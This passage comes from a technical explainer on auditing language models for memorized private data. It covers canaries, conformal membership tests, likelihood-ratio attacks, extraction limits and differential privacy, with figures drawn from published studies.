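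They then trained many models on the same financial news with a canary from a set of about 2³⁰ possible values, varying the number of insertions and the training settings. The search always recovered the canary when its estimated exposure was above 33 bits and never when it was below 31. Recovery starts slightly above 30 bits because exposure is estimated from a fitted curve. At 30 bits, the curve predicts that about one alternative will rank ahead of the canary, and at 33 bits it predicts an average of one eighth.

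This threshold applies to an attacker who gets a single guess. An attacker who can check many candidates elsewhere can find a secret that has less exposure. For example, if a nine-digit secret has 20 bits of exposure, an attacker can find it by checking the 1,000 numbers the model ranks as most likely.

In the Enron experiment, the search recovered three of the ten real secrets: a social security number with an estimated exposure of 32 bits and two credit card numbers with 48 and 52. The other seven had between 10 and 36 bits. Nobody drew these secrets at random, so the 2⁻ᵗ bound is only a guide, but even an exposure of 10 bits would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 cases. The models had therefore very probably memorized something about all ten. One social security number that the search missed had an estimated exposure of 22 bits. If that estimate is right, an attacker who could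 check the 240 most probable numbers would have found it.

### Comparing ways to train

Canaries are particularly useful for choosing between training methods, because the auditor can plant the same canary in every model's training data and compare the results. Carlini and colleagues trained small models of equal size, updating the weights after each batch of 16 or 128 training examples. The models predicted ordinary text almost equally well, so a developer comparing only accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either batch size. But average exposure was 9 bits with the smaller batches and 32.5 bits with the larger ones.

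They also tested common techniques for preventing overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it gets worse on new text. None stopped the search from extracting the canary. Exposure had already peaked by the time overfitting began, so avoiding overfitting doesn't prevent memorization.

Training with differential privacy lowered exposure. Across seven models trained with different amounts of noise, the canary's estimated exposure was between 1.1 and 3.6 bits, compared with 31 bits for the best model trained without differential privacy. Carlini and colleagues conclude that the method "fully eliminates the memorization effect". One canary per model is too little evidence for that conclusion, because the test could easily have missed memorization worth two or three bits of exposure. Two of the seven models had ε values of 200 million and one billion, which are so large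 that the mathematical guarantee was meaningless. Their canaries still had only about 3 bits of exposure, so a low measurement does not show that a model has a strong guarantee.

### The Smart Compose test

*The Secret Sharer* ran its largest experiment on Smart Compose, a Google system that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. The model was trained on the emails of millions of users, and any user might see a suggestion derived from someone else's message. Each canary was a sequence of five or seven random words. The first two and last two were known context, and the one or three in the middle were the secret. Canaries appeared between one and 10,000 times in the training data, which contained more than a billion word sequences.

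Canaries that occurred about once in a billion sequences had negligible exposure. Even after 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only about 10 bits. Three random words from a vocabulary of tens of thousands can form at least a trillion combinations, so 10 bits would leave about a billion or more candidates ranked ahead of the right one. If the secret were a single word, 10 bits would put it somewhere in the top 100.

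Carlini and colleagues attribute the low values to the large amount of training data, in which each canary was comparatively rare. Later work supports this explanation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with one and eight billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and planted passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times each. Models memorized the same text better when it was in the smaller dataset. The Smart Compose figures therefore don't apply to a company that trains on much less email, where 10,000 copies of a sentence would be a far larger share of the data.

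The researchers concluded from these results, and from limits on how much the model could learn from any small group of users, that they could "empirically ensure that the model is never at risk" of exposing private word sequences from any individual user's emails. The canaries support only the much narrower claim that the model did not memorize random word sequences in these two formats, at these frequencies, strongly enough for the search to find them.

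A claim of "never" would require ruling out rare exceptions. Because canaries are drawn at random, the rule of three applies. If 1,000 canaries with the same format and frequency had all stayed far below the extraction threshold, the 95% upper bound on the share of such sequences above it would still be 0.3%. In the emails of millions of users, that could be thousands of sequences. A finding of "negligible" exposure is also a null result. An exposure of 3 or 4 bits for a single canary is indistinguishable from chance, so weak memorization would have gone undetected.

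"Any private word sequences" includes more than random words. Even without memorization, a model finds a confidential sentence in ordinary English more probable than random words, and an attacker has fewer plausible versions to consider. Canary exposure may also be a poor guide to individual real records. In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) studied models that predict where people will go next. They found no correlation between canary exposure and their own measures of how well the models had memorized real journeys.

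The researchers acknowledge that they computed exposure only from the model's inputs and outputs, and that its weights and internal activations might allow stronger measures. The limits on what the model could learn from any few users are a different kind of evidence, because they restrict training itself. If anything could justify the word "never", it would be those limits, and the canaries could only help check that they worked.

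### Secret codes in fine-tuned models

Much of today's private data enters models through fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a small, specialized dataset. The datasets in Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiments had between about 10,000 and 66,000 examples, so a few copies of a canary made up a much larger share of the data than in Smart Compose.

Four of their models process both images and text. The researchers fine-tuned these models to locate buttons and fields in screenshots, and added canaries in which the model had to type a code such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP. They masked the code in the screenshot, so the model could produce it only by memorizing which code belonged to which image. After training, they ranked each code against 19,999 random alternatives and separately checked whether the model typed it under greedy decoding. With 72 codes and three training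 runs, they had 216 results for each combination of model and number of repetitions.

Ranking revealed memorization well before the models began to output the codes. When each code had appeared once or twice in training, no model output any code correctly, but some codes already ranked first, which has a one in 20,000 chance of happening by luck. After eight appearances, at least 28% of the codes ranked first in each model, but at least one model still output none of them. The largest model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, ranked 199 of 216 codes first after 16 appearances but output only 73. After 32 appearances, every code ranked first in all four models, and each model output at least 96% of them. An audit based on generation alone could therefore have found no memorization after eight appearances in a model that would output nearly every code after 32.

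Ranking first among 20,000 candidates also doesn't show that a code ranks first among all possible codes. The format allows 2⁴³ codes, or about 8.8 trillion, so one that beats 19,999 random alternatives could still have up to 1.3 billion others ahead of it, at 95% confidence. Its estimated exposure is 14.3 bits, the most a sample of this size allows, while the maximum across all possible codes is 43 bits.

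The study also found that exposure depends on when a canary appears in training and on the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model, as well as on the number of repetitions. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to classify questions from bank customers, and planted four-digit codes that appeared eight times each. With a constant learning rate, median exposure was 3.7 bits for codes in the first fifth of training and 13.3 bits, the maximum possible, for codes in the last fifth. With a rate that gradually fell towards zero, it was 8.8 bits for the early codes and 1.3 bits for the late ones. An auditor who planted canaries only near the end of a run with a falling rate would find almost no memorization, even if the model had memorized records from the beginning.

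A canary's exposure can also depend on the other canaries in the training run. In the same task, codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 bits when every canary appeared four times. The median rose to the maximum when the run also included canaries that appeared up to 64 times. Those runs contained more canary text in total, so the experiment doesn't show whether the more frequent canaries or the extra text caused the increase.

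If the model has memorized none of the canaries in a training run, their ranks are independent, so the 2.0-bit test for 20 canaries remains valid. Once the model memorizes some, canaries can raise or lower one another's exposure. Sixty-four canaries in one run then provide less information about how strongly the model memorizes than 64 separate measurements would, and the auditor needs several training runs to learn how much the result varies.

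## How can an audit tell a memorized secret from a lucky guess?

An auditor can compare a canary with the values that could have been drawn but weren't, but a real secret has no such comparison group. If everyone at a company has an email address of the form firstname.lastname@company.com, a model that has seen a few of them can complete the address of an employee it has never encountered. To tell such guesses from memorization, the auditor has to check how often the model completes comparable records that it never trained on.

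### Reproduction without memorization

A model can also reproduce a text because the text is in the prompt. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model, the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and told it to repeat them. It did so exactly for 70.1% of those entries and for 70.6% of 3,000 entries from after the end of its training data. Without the second group for comparison, the first result would look like a serious leak.

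In 2024, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorized if a search finds a prompt shorter than the text that makes the model output it. Cooper and colleagues applied a slightly relaxed version of this rule to the model Llama 2 13B and found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. That prompt included several words from the remark. The model may well have memorized the Gretzky quotation, but passing this test is not evidence that it did.

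### The conformal test

The remedy that Cooper and colleagues propose is a conformal test, which uses only the rank of a record's score among the scores of matched controls. It has five steps:

1. Fix the model, the prompts, the sampling method and the score, which is usually the generation probability. Also choose the highest acceptable false-positive rate, α.
2. Draw N controls by the same rule as the candidates (the records to test), with the same source, format and length.
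3. Score the candidate and all the controls in exactly the same way.
4. Compute p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1).
5. Claim memorization if p is no greater than α.

If the model never trained on the candidate and the matching is good, the candidate is one more draw from the same pool. Its score is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 scores, so p is 5% or below at most 5% of the time. This holds for any distribution of scores. The 1 in the numerator counts the candidate itself, and ties count against a claim of memorization.

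Suppose a company wants to know whether its assistant has memorized one customer's delivery address. As controls, it uses the addresses of 99 customers whom it left out of the training data. The model gives the true address a probability of 1 in 2,000, and two of the controls score at least as high. Then

p = (1 + 2) / (99 + 1) = 3%

At α = 5%, the company concludes that the model memorized the address. At α = 1%, it can't, because the candidate would have to score higher than all 99 controls, and it doesn't. Equivalently, the candidate has to score strictly higher than the Kth-highest control, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down. Here K is 5 at the 5% level and 1 at the 1% level.

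The numerator is never less than 1, so p is never less than 1/(N + 1). With 99 controls, the strictest test has a false-positive rate of 1%, and a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls. A company that sets α at 0.1% but uses only 99 controls will get a null result even if its model reproduces every address it was trained on.

The guaranteed false-positive rate is an average over possible sets of controls, and a set that happens to score unusually low gives a higher rate. With 5,000 controls and a threshold at the fifth-highest score, the average rate is 0.1%, but for 95% of sets the rate lies between about 0.03% and 0.2%. The guarantee also applies to each candidate separately, so an auditor who tests 5,000 unmemorized records at 0.1% should expect about five false alarms. A simple way to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% is to test each candidate at 5% divided by the number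 of candidates, but for 1,000 candidates this requires 19,999 controls.

### How much Wikipedia does a model memorize?

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages that were in the training data, from Wikipedia entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and had it continue the text by greedy decoding.

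| Length of the ending | Members reproduced exactly | False-positive rate from the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The right-hand column includes the extra 1 from the formula for p, so 1.84% means the model reproduced 91 of the 5,000 controls. It reproduced unseen short endings about a quarter as often as short endings from its training data. An audit that tested only training data would have counted the whole 7.54% as memorization. For 50-token endings, 0.04% means the model reproduced one control, which turned out to contain older text.

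Short endings look more memorized than long ones when the score is how often the model reproduces them. Long endings look more memorized when the score is the generation probability and α is 0.1%. At that α, a 10-token ending counts as memorized only if its probability is above 0.95, because the model assigns probabilities close to 1 to some short endings it has not seen. The threshold for a 50-token ending is only about 1 in 110,000. After subtracting the false-positive rate, the researchers could attribute 2.64% of the long endings and 1.06% of the short ones to memorization.

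How strongly a match suggests memorization depends on how predictable the string is, and length is only a rough guide to predictability. A random nine-digit number is practically unguessable, but a street or email address of the same length may be easy to guess, so an auditor can't interpret a match on one without controls.

### Controls that the model has already seen

A control page from 2024 can quote text from 2015, which the model may have seen in training. Cooper and colleagues checked their 5,000 Wikipedia controls by hand, with the help of AI agents, and found that 12 contained text from before the end of the training data. Ten of these were among the highest-scoring controls, which affect the threshold most. At the strictest level, the threshold is the highest control score, so one contaminated control can set it. When the researchers removed all 12, the share of 50-token endings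 they could attribute to memorization rose from 0.44% to 3.06%.

They call such contamination conservative because it can only suppress claims of memorization. That reassures a developer facing an accusation, but it also means that a privacy audit can miss leaks.

A model can still learn a text from overlapping passages after every exact copy is removed from its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token training sequences whose second half the models could complete from the first. They then deleted every exact occurrence of these sequences and trained new models from scratch, which still completed up to 40% of them. When the researchers deleted every passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target sequence,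 the share completed fell to about 1%.

The title suggests that completing a text is weak evidence of having trained on it. Cooper and colleagues reply that the training data still contained near-copies of the deleted text, and that a near-copy should count as a member. They define a control as a non-member only if the training data contained nothing within a chosen edit distance of it. The results of Liu and colleagues largely support this reply. They found near-duplicates of every sequence in a random sample of the surviving ones. The sequences that survived the strictest filter were mostly predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the deletion experiment on a smaller OLMo model, found that the memorized texts included many software licenses and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different versions.

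The two groups therefore disagree more about what "trained on" means than about what models do. An auditor can't show that a secret is absent from the training data by searching for exact copies. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this by fine-tuning models on many copies of a text, with about half the tokens replaced at random. Even a model with half a billion parameters then completed the original word for word, although an exact search of the fine-tuning data for longer passages of it would have found nothing. Similarly, deleting the email with the payroll number does not help much if a colleague repeated the number in a reply with spaces between the digits.

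### Controls that are harder to predict

Unseen controls can still bias the audit if they differ from the candidates in some other way. If they are harder to predict than the candidates, the auditor will set the threshold too low and mistake ordinary prediction for memorization.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes membership tests useless as proof that a developer trained on someone's data, unless it was random which records became controls. Outsiders usually take their controls from after the model's training cutoff, so the controls mention newer events than the supposed members do. One proposed fix is to compare documents from the month before the cutoff with documents from the month after. But developers don't always report the cutoff accurately, and they may have collected a particular source a year earlier, in which case none of the supposed members from that source were in the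 training data. Another is to compare a published article with its unpublished drafts. But the final version is usually more polished, and other websites may have quoted it.

They also make the more basic objection that an outsider can't measure the false-positive rate that matters, which is the chance that a model trained without this record would still score high on it. The outsider has only one model and can't retrain it. Suppose that half of all models trained without the record would predict it easily by coincidence, while none would predict the controls easily. An auditor using the controls would then estimate a false-positive rate of zero, although the true rate is 50%. Drawing the record itself at random solves this, because the false-positive rate can then be calculated from the draw, however training turned out. Canaries are drawn this way. Zhang and colleagues also accept the extraction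 of long passages as evidence, because a model would hardly ever produce such a passage by coincidence.

Their objection applies to the Wikipedia experiment too. Many other training documents may also have covered the events described in a 2022 entry, whereas none covered events in 2024. The older entries might then be easier to predict even if they were not in the training data, and part of the gap between 7.54% and 1.84% would not be due to memorization of those entries. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that matching is a best effort and that mismatched controls can raise the real false-positive rate above the stated one.

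### Phantom disclosures

A company that chooses its own training data can avoid most of these problems by picking the controls at random before training. In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Google researchers (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) use this approach to audit synthetic data, which is artificial text released in place of private records. They flip a coin for each record to decide whether it goes into the training half or the held-out half. They generate synthetic data from the training half only, then search it for details that belong to exactly one person in the original data, such as a phone number.

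A match with the held-out half is called a phantom disclosure. The synthetic data contains a real person's phone number, but the system did not learn it from that person's record. The model may have picked up common area codes, it may already have learned the format of phone numbers, or its developer may have originally trained it on data that included the held-out record. The auditor doesn't need to know which of these happened, because if the system had learned nothing from individual records, each match would be equally likely to come from either half. Only an excess of matches with the training half is therefore evidence of a leak. Phantom disclosures can still cause trouble, since the person whose number appears may not care how it got there.

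In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small model on financial documents with fictitious personal details, then used it to generate 100,000 synthetic documents. They found 763 matches with personal details, 492 from the training half and 271 from the held-out half. Counting all 763 as leaks would therefore have overstated the leak considerably. But the training half's excess over the held-out half is far too large to be chance. If every match belonged to a different person, 416 matches from the training half would have been enough for their test to detect a leak at the 5% level.

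After private training with DP-SGD, the model produced only 26 matches, 15 from the training half and 11 from the held-out half, and the test found no leak. But with 26 matches, the test needed at least 20 from the training half to detect a leak. If the training half's share had been as high as for the first model, about 64%, it would have had only 17 matches, and the test would have missed the leak.

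Matches from the same record are not independent, which can weaken the test much further. The researchers also had a model rewrite comments from the *New York Times* website, and looked for rare sequences of 11 to 20 words that survived. Of 1,368 matches, 1,358 came from the training half, yet the test did not detect a leak, because a few comments supplied most of the matches and overlapping sequences from one comment all depend on the same coin flip. When the researchers compared the comments' meaning instead of their exact words, they found clear evidence of leakage. Amin and colleagues say that a test like theirs can only disprove safety, although they consider a null result informative if the audit finds few disclosures and looks for the kinds that matter.

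### Memorized but out of reach

The gap between detecting memorization and extracting it is even wider for books than for canaries. Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on four whole books from its training data, pairing each with a newer book by the same author, such as Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with *The Secret of Secrets* from 2025. For every 50-token passage, they calculated the probability that the model would produce it after the preceding 50 tokens. They removed the newer books' quotations from older works, since one of them repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". They then set the threshold for each pair at the highest probability of any remaining passage in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

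The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²¹ for *The Da Vinci Code* to 10⁻²⁷ for *The Hunger Games*. They are this small because each is a product of 50 token probabilities. An average of 38% per token gives about 10⁻²¹, and no passage in Brown's new book had a higher probability than that. Passages above the threshold covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Because this method compares each book with only one other, it has no false-positive rate, and the threshold's reliability depends on how well the two books match.

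By the formula for repeated attempts, a model that produces a passage with probability 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of producing it. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore use the term "extractable memorization" only for text that passes the threshold and that an attacker can obtain with near certainty within a realistic number of queries. With a limit of 100,000 queries, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* meets both conditions.

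The limit is a choice, and text just beyond it can still leak. The weaker payroll leak, which takes about 150,000 attempts to reach a 95% chance of appearing, would not count as extractable under this limit, but an attacker who made 100,000 attempts would have an 86% chance of seeing the number.

An attacker can also extract text with beam search, which follows many probable continuations at once. Cooper and colleagues used a version that returns 800 continuations with about as much computation as 20 random samples. It recovered passages covering 1.8% of *The Da Vinci Code* that random sampling would not have produced within 100,000 attempts. Beam search can find such passages because a continuation can have a tiny probability and still be among the most probable. An attacker looking for a secret would still have to work out which of the 800 continuations was right.

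### The secrets that the test misses

The conformal test limits false alarms but not missed secrets. All 5,000 Wikipedia candidates were in the training data, but at α = 0.1% the test flagged fewer than 3% of them as memorized. The model presumably had not memorized most of the others, but the test cannot distinguish those from memorized passages it missed. Joseph Finder's novel *Killer Instinct* was also in Llama's training data, and only one of its passages cleared the threshold.

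How much an audit finds also depends on how many false alarms the auditor will accept. For the 50-token Wikipedia endings, the share attributable to memorization rose from 2.64% at α = 0.1% to about 9% at 1% and about 18% at 10%, even after subtracting the false positives. Cooper and colleagues recommend a low α because researchers consider a false claim of memorization worse than a missed one. A low α makes sense when the result may be used in a copyright lawsuit, but an auditor working for the employee with the payroll number should accept more false alarms and investigate each one.

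## How much can membership inference reveal?

Most of the passages that the conformal test flagged in *The Da Vinci Code* were far too improbable for anyone to extract. Membership inference is a search for faint traces like these. It cannot reveal the payroll number, but confirming that a record was in the training data can itself be a serious leak. If a clinic fine-tunes a model on messages from patients with HIV, anyone who can confirm that a person's message was in the data learns that person's diagnosis.

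### From a score to a verdict

Membership inference usually starts with the model's loss on a record, which is the average of −log(probability) over the record's tokens. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so the simplest attack flags every record whose loss is below some threshold. But this mostly flags predictable text. Suppose the company's assistant gives a routine meeting reminder a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and the equally long payroll email a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. The reminder has the lower loss only because meeting reminders are all alike.

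To correct for this, the auditor compares the probability the model gives the record with the probability from a reference model that did not train on it. For a fine-tuned model, the reference can be the same model before fine-tuning. If the earlier model gave the reminder a probability of 10⁻⁴¹ and the payroll email 10⁻⁶⁸, fine-tuning made the reminder 10 times as probable and the payroll email 100 million times as probable. The payroll email now stands out because it scores 8 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, while the reminder scores 1.

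The auditor still needs a threshold, and can set one by scoring 1,000 emails that the model certainly did not train on and choosing the score that ten of them exceed. This gives an FPR of 1%. If 200 of 1,000 training emails also exceed it, the TPR is 20%. Random guessing would give a TPR equal to the FPR, so this attack finds 20 times as many members as chance would. A lower threshold raises both rates. Researchers often summarize performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR. It equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

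### The likelihood-ratio attack

A single reference model shows how predictable a record is, but not how much its loss varies between training runs. A drop of 0.2 could be a clear sign of training for one email and ordinary noise for another. The likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, measures this variation directly:

1. Train many reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of records. About half of the models will then have trained on any given record.
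2. Compute the record's loss under every reference model, keeping the models that trained on it apart from those that did not.
3. Fit a distribution, such as a bell curve, to each group of losses.
4. Compute the record's loss under the audited model. Divide the height of the "trained on it" curve at that loss by the height of the other curve.
5. Flag the record if the ratio is above a threshold chosen from the scores of non-members.

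For example, an email might have an average loss of 2.8 under models that trained on it and 3.0 under models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If its loss under the audited model is 2.75, the ratio is about 20, meaning this loss is about 20 times as likely if the model trained on the email as if it did not. A standard legal disclaimer could have the same loss but averages of 2.74 and 2.76. Its ratio would be 1, which is no evidence either way.

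### Why a low false-positive rate matters

An attacker might have messages from a million people and want to know which 1,000 of them are in the training data. An attack with a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 10% would flag 500 members, but also 99,900 non-members, so only about one flag in 200 would be right. An attack with a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 0.001% would flag 50 members and about ten non-members, so about five flags in six would be right. The attacker could act on the second attack's flags, even though it finds only a tenth as many members.

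Average accuracy can hide an attack that exposes only a few people. Suppose an attack identifies 100 of 10,000 members with certainty and guesses at random about the other 9,900 and about 10,000 non-members. Its accuracy is 50.25% and its AUC is 0.505, both close to chance, even though 100 people are fully exposed. Researchers therefore report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%. An audit that reports only an AUC close to 0.5 does not rule out a severe leak for a few people.

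### Strong attacks on language models

Training a large language model is expensive, so most attacks on these models did not use reference models, and many of those attacks did little better than guessing. It was unclear whether the attacks were too weak or the models leaked little. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA on a much larger scale in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, a later version of the study with more than 4,000 reference models. They trained models with between 10 million and one billion parameters on web pages. Most of the attacks used 128 reference models, 64 that had trained on a given page and 64 that had not.

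When the models went through their data once, with about 20 tokens per parameter, the attack worked, but not well, with AUCs between 0.547 and 0.699. The largest model had one of the lowest AUCs, 0.553, and a model with 85 million parameters had the highest. But when every model trained on the same 8.3 million pages, larger models leaked more.

Doubling the number of reference models from 256 to 512 raised the AUC by only 0.2%, so adding more would hardly have helped. Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what attacks that use less compute could achieve in the same setting. This expectation is reasonable but unproven, since someone could still find a score that reveals more than the loss.

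Training on the same data more than once made the attack much stronger. Against a model with 44 million parameters, the attack's AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the data and 0.744 after two passes through half as much data. Against a model with 140 million parameters, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. A company that fine-tunes a model on its email for several passes therefore can't treat the single-pass results as reassuring.

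Whether an attack flags an individual record can also depend on chance. The researchers trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same half-million pages, changing only the order of the pages. The attack's AUC was almost the same every time, at about 0.75. But at an FPR of 2%, its results for 18.4% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, which means that it flagged each of these members in 52 to 75 of the 127 models.

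Hayes and colleagues conclude that even a correct flag on such a record is not reliable evidence of membership. Judging by their figures, the problem is worse for records without a flag. Only 0.03% of non-members had coin-flip verdicts, so a flag still makes membership more likely. But if the payroll email goes unflagged in half of the models trained on it, the absence of a flag only halves the odds that it was in the training data. Retraining on the same emails in a different order could reverse the verdict.

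### When membership inference and extraction disagree

Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the records that LiRA flags most confidently are the easiest to extract. They took the 1,000 pages with the highest scores for a 140-million-parameter model, of which 713 were members. For each page, they gave the model 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50. The highest probability was 0.0067, enough for an attacker to extract the passage with about 450 attempts. For most pages it was around 10⁻⁴⁴ or less. The researchers found no correlation between membership inference and extraction.

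There was so little extractable text that a correlation would have been hard to detect even if one existed. However, the membership score that Noor and colleagues tested on extractable secrets did little better.

If membership inference succeeds but extraction fails, the clinic's patients have lost their privacy but the payroll employee has not. The result is still a reason to try stronger extraction attacks.

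Extraction can also succeed where membership inference fails. LiRA measures how much training on one record changes a model's predictions. If the payroll number also appears in a colleague's reply, models that never trained on the original email may predict the number almost perfectly. The likelihood ratio for the original email is then close to 1, so the attack does not flag it, even though anyone can extract the number. A negative membership test on a record therefore does not show that the secrets in it are safe.

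### Canaries that are easier to detect

The choice of canary can matter as much as the choice of attack. Panda, Tang and colleagues point out in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (2025) that developers who plant canaries tend to find little memorization, while researchers who try to extract real data from similar models find a lot. Their explanation is that extraction finds whatever the model memorized best, whereas developers usually plant random tokens, which may not be the easiest for a model to memorize.

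The researchers fine-tuned ten models on two public datasets, and made most of their canaries by adding a single secret token to an ordinary piece of text. They compared the older design, which uses a random token as the secret, with designs that use tokens that are rare in the training data, pairs of tokens that seldom occur together, or new tokens added to the vocabulary for the audit. A language model stores a separate list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Because no other training text contains the new token, its numbers change noticeably only if the model trains on the canary.

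Every test used the simplest attack, a threshold on the loss with no reference models. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the new designs raised the TPR at 1% FPR from 4.2% to 49.6%. In another test, on GPT-2 XL, new-token canaries reached a TPR of 33.2%. Random-token canaries had a TPR of 1.0%, the same as guessing, so an auditor who had planted only those would have detected no leakage.

The GPT-2 XL result also depended on how the researchers trained the model and scored the canaries. They did both using the loss on the whole canary, including the ordinary text before the secret. When they used only the loss on the secret token, the TPR rose to 42.0% for random tokens and 65.4% for new ones. Multiplying the learning rate by 2.5 also raised the TPR for new tokens from 28.2% to 54.6% in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

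A TPR of 49.6% shows that this kind of training can leave some records badly exposed. It does not mean that an attacker could identify half of all real emails, because real emails do not contain tokens invented for an audit. Panda and colleagues consider worst-case exposure the right thing to measure when auditing differential privacy, because that guarantee has to hold for every possible record, however strange.

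### How random should a canary be?

Canaries can also be too strange for a model to memorize. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues used Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to write canaries in the form of emails that someone at a large energy company could have written around the year 2000. They varied how random the emails were by changing the sampling temperature, since a higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely. At a temperature of 0.8, the model wrote plausible notes about propane deliveries. At 2.0, the emails began normally and then turned into nonsense, and at 3.0 they were mostly fragments of words in many scripts.

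For each temperature, the researchers made 6,000 canaries, planted a random 3,000 among the Enron emails and held out the other 3,000 as matched controls. They then fine-tuned Gemma on the emails with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. They scored each canary by comparing its probability before and after fine-tuning.

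Canaries generated at high temperatures were the easiest to identify as members of the training data. Canaries made of completely random tokens did worse unless each one appeared 30 times. In an extraction test, where the model had to supply the last ten tokens of a canary, canaries generated at moderate temperatures (0.8 to 1.5) worked best. An auditor may need different canaries for membership inference and extraction.

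The best temperature also depended on the adapter's size, which is set by its rank. In the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma, with ten copies of each canary, temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0 worked best at rank 4, 1.5 at rank 16 and 2.0 at rank 64. When the researchers trained all the model's weights instead of an adapter, the attack identified even the random-token canaries perfectly. A small adapter apparently has too little capacity to store text very unlike what the model already writes.

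Mitchell and colleagues note that *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, an ICLR 2026 benchmark of privately adapted models, also found that LoRA gives more protection to data unlike what the model saw before. This can mislead an auditor, because random-token canaries may show no leak from a small adapter even though ordinary emails, which are much closer to the model's earlier training data, are less protected.

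The researchers also fine-tuned a model with DP-SGD, but added so little noise that the formal guarantee was practically meaningless. They regard a leak as worrying if an attack can reach a TPR of 75% at an FPR of 25%. Attacks reached this threshold only with canaries written by the language model. An auditor who used any of the older designs, including real emails and rare token pairs, could have concluded that this amount of noise was enough.

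### Random strings already in the data

An auditor can't plant canaries in a finished model. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using random strings that were already in the training data instead. One example is a cryptographic hash, a long string of digits and letters that programmers use to identify a version of a file. Hashes behave like random draws from a known format, so the auditor can generate as many new ones as needed to serve as matched controls that the model has almost certainly never seen.

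The paper reports that this makes it possible to audit differential privacy without retraining the model. It also helps with dataset inference, which tests whether a developer trained on a whole dataset and normally requires a private held-out sample of similar data. Suppose a dataset contains 500 independent hashes, and the auditor ranks each against 99 new ones. If the model never saw the originals, about five should rank first by chance. One hash ranking first is weak evidence, but the probability that 25 or more would do so by chance is less than one in a billion.

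As with the name Harry Potter, the inference fails if the string also appears elsewhere, and the hash of a popular software release may be on hundreds of web pages. Even if a test finds no memorized hashes, the model may still have memorized sentences about people.

### The same emails under two attacks

Mitchell and colleagues also directly compare a weak attack with a strong one. They had the fine-tuned Gemma model write 100,000 synthetic emails and assumed an attacker would see only these. The weak attack counts how often each pair of neighboring tokens occurs in the synthetic emails and gives a canary a high score if its pairs are common. The strong attack fine-tunes another copy of Gemma on the synthetic emails and measures how much more probable each canary becomes. It can detect slight shifts in wording and topic across thousands of emails, even if none of them repeats any part of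 a canary.

The researchers tried both attacks on canaries generated at a temperature of 2.0, with ten copies of each in the original training data. At a false positive rate of 1%, guessing would identify about 30 of the 3,000 canaries, while the weak attack identified about 45 and the strong attack about 980. The synthetic emails were the same in both cases, so an auditor who tried only the weak attack would have judged them nearly safe. Whether an attack fails depends on its strength as well as on how much the model leaks.

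## How does an audit turn correct guesses into a lower bound on leakage?

In one of Panda and colleagues' tests, an attack reached a TPR of 49.6% at an FPR of 1%. Mitchell and colleagues regard a TPR of 75% at an FPR of 25% as worrying. Auditors compare such results by converting each to a single number, ε, from the definition of differential privacy. The first result gives an ε of about 3.9 and the second about 1.1, before any allowance for chance.

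### Differential privacy as a limit on attacks

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of a training procedure rather than of one finished model. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data and in any noise the developer adds, so the same dataset can lead to many different models. Suppose D is the company's email archive and D′ is the same archive without the payroll message. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets that differ in one unit of data, in either order, and for every set S of possible results,

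P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one unit of data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from an allowance δ that is usually tiny, such as 10⁻⁵. The unit might be one email or all of one person's emails. If ε and δ are both 0, the payroll message has no effect on the model. If ε is 1, the message can make some results 2.7 times as probable, and if ε is 8, nearly 3,000 times.

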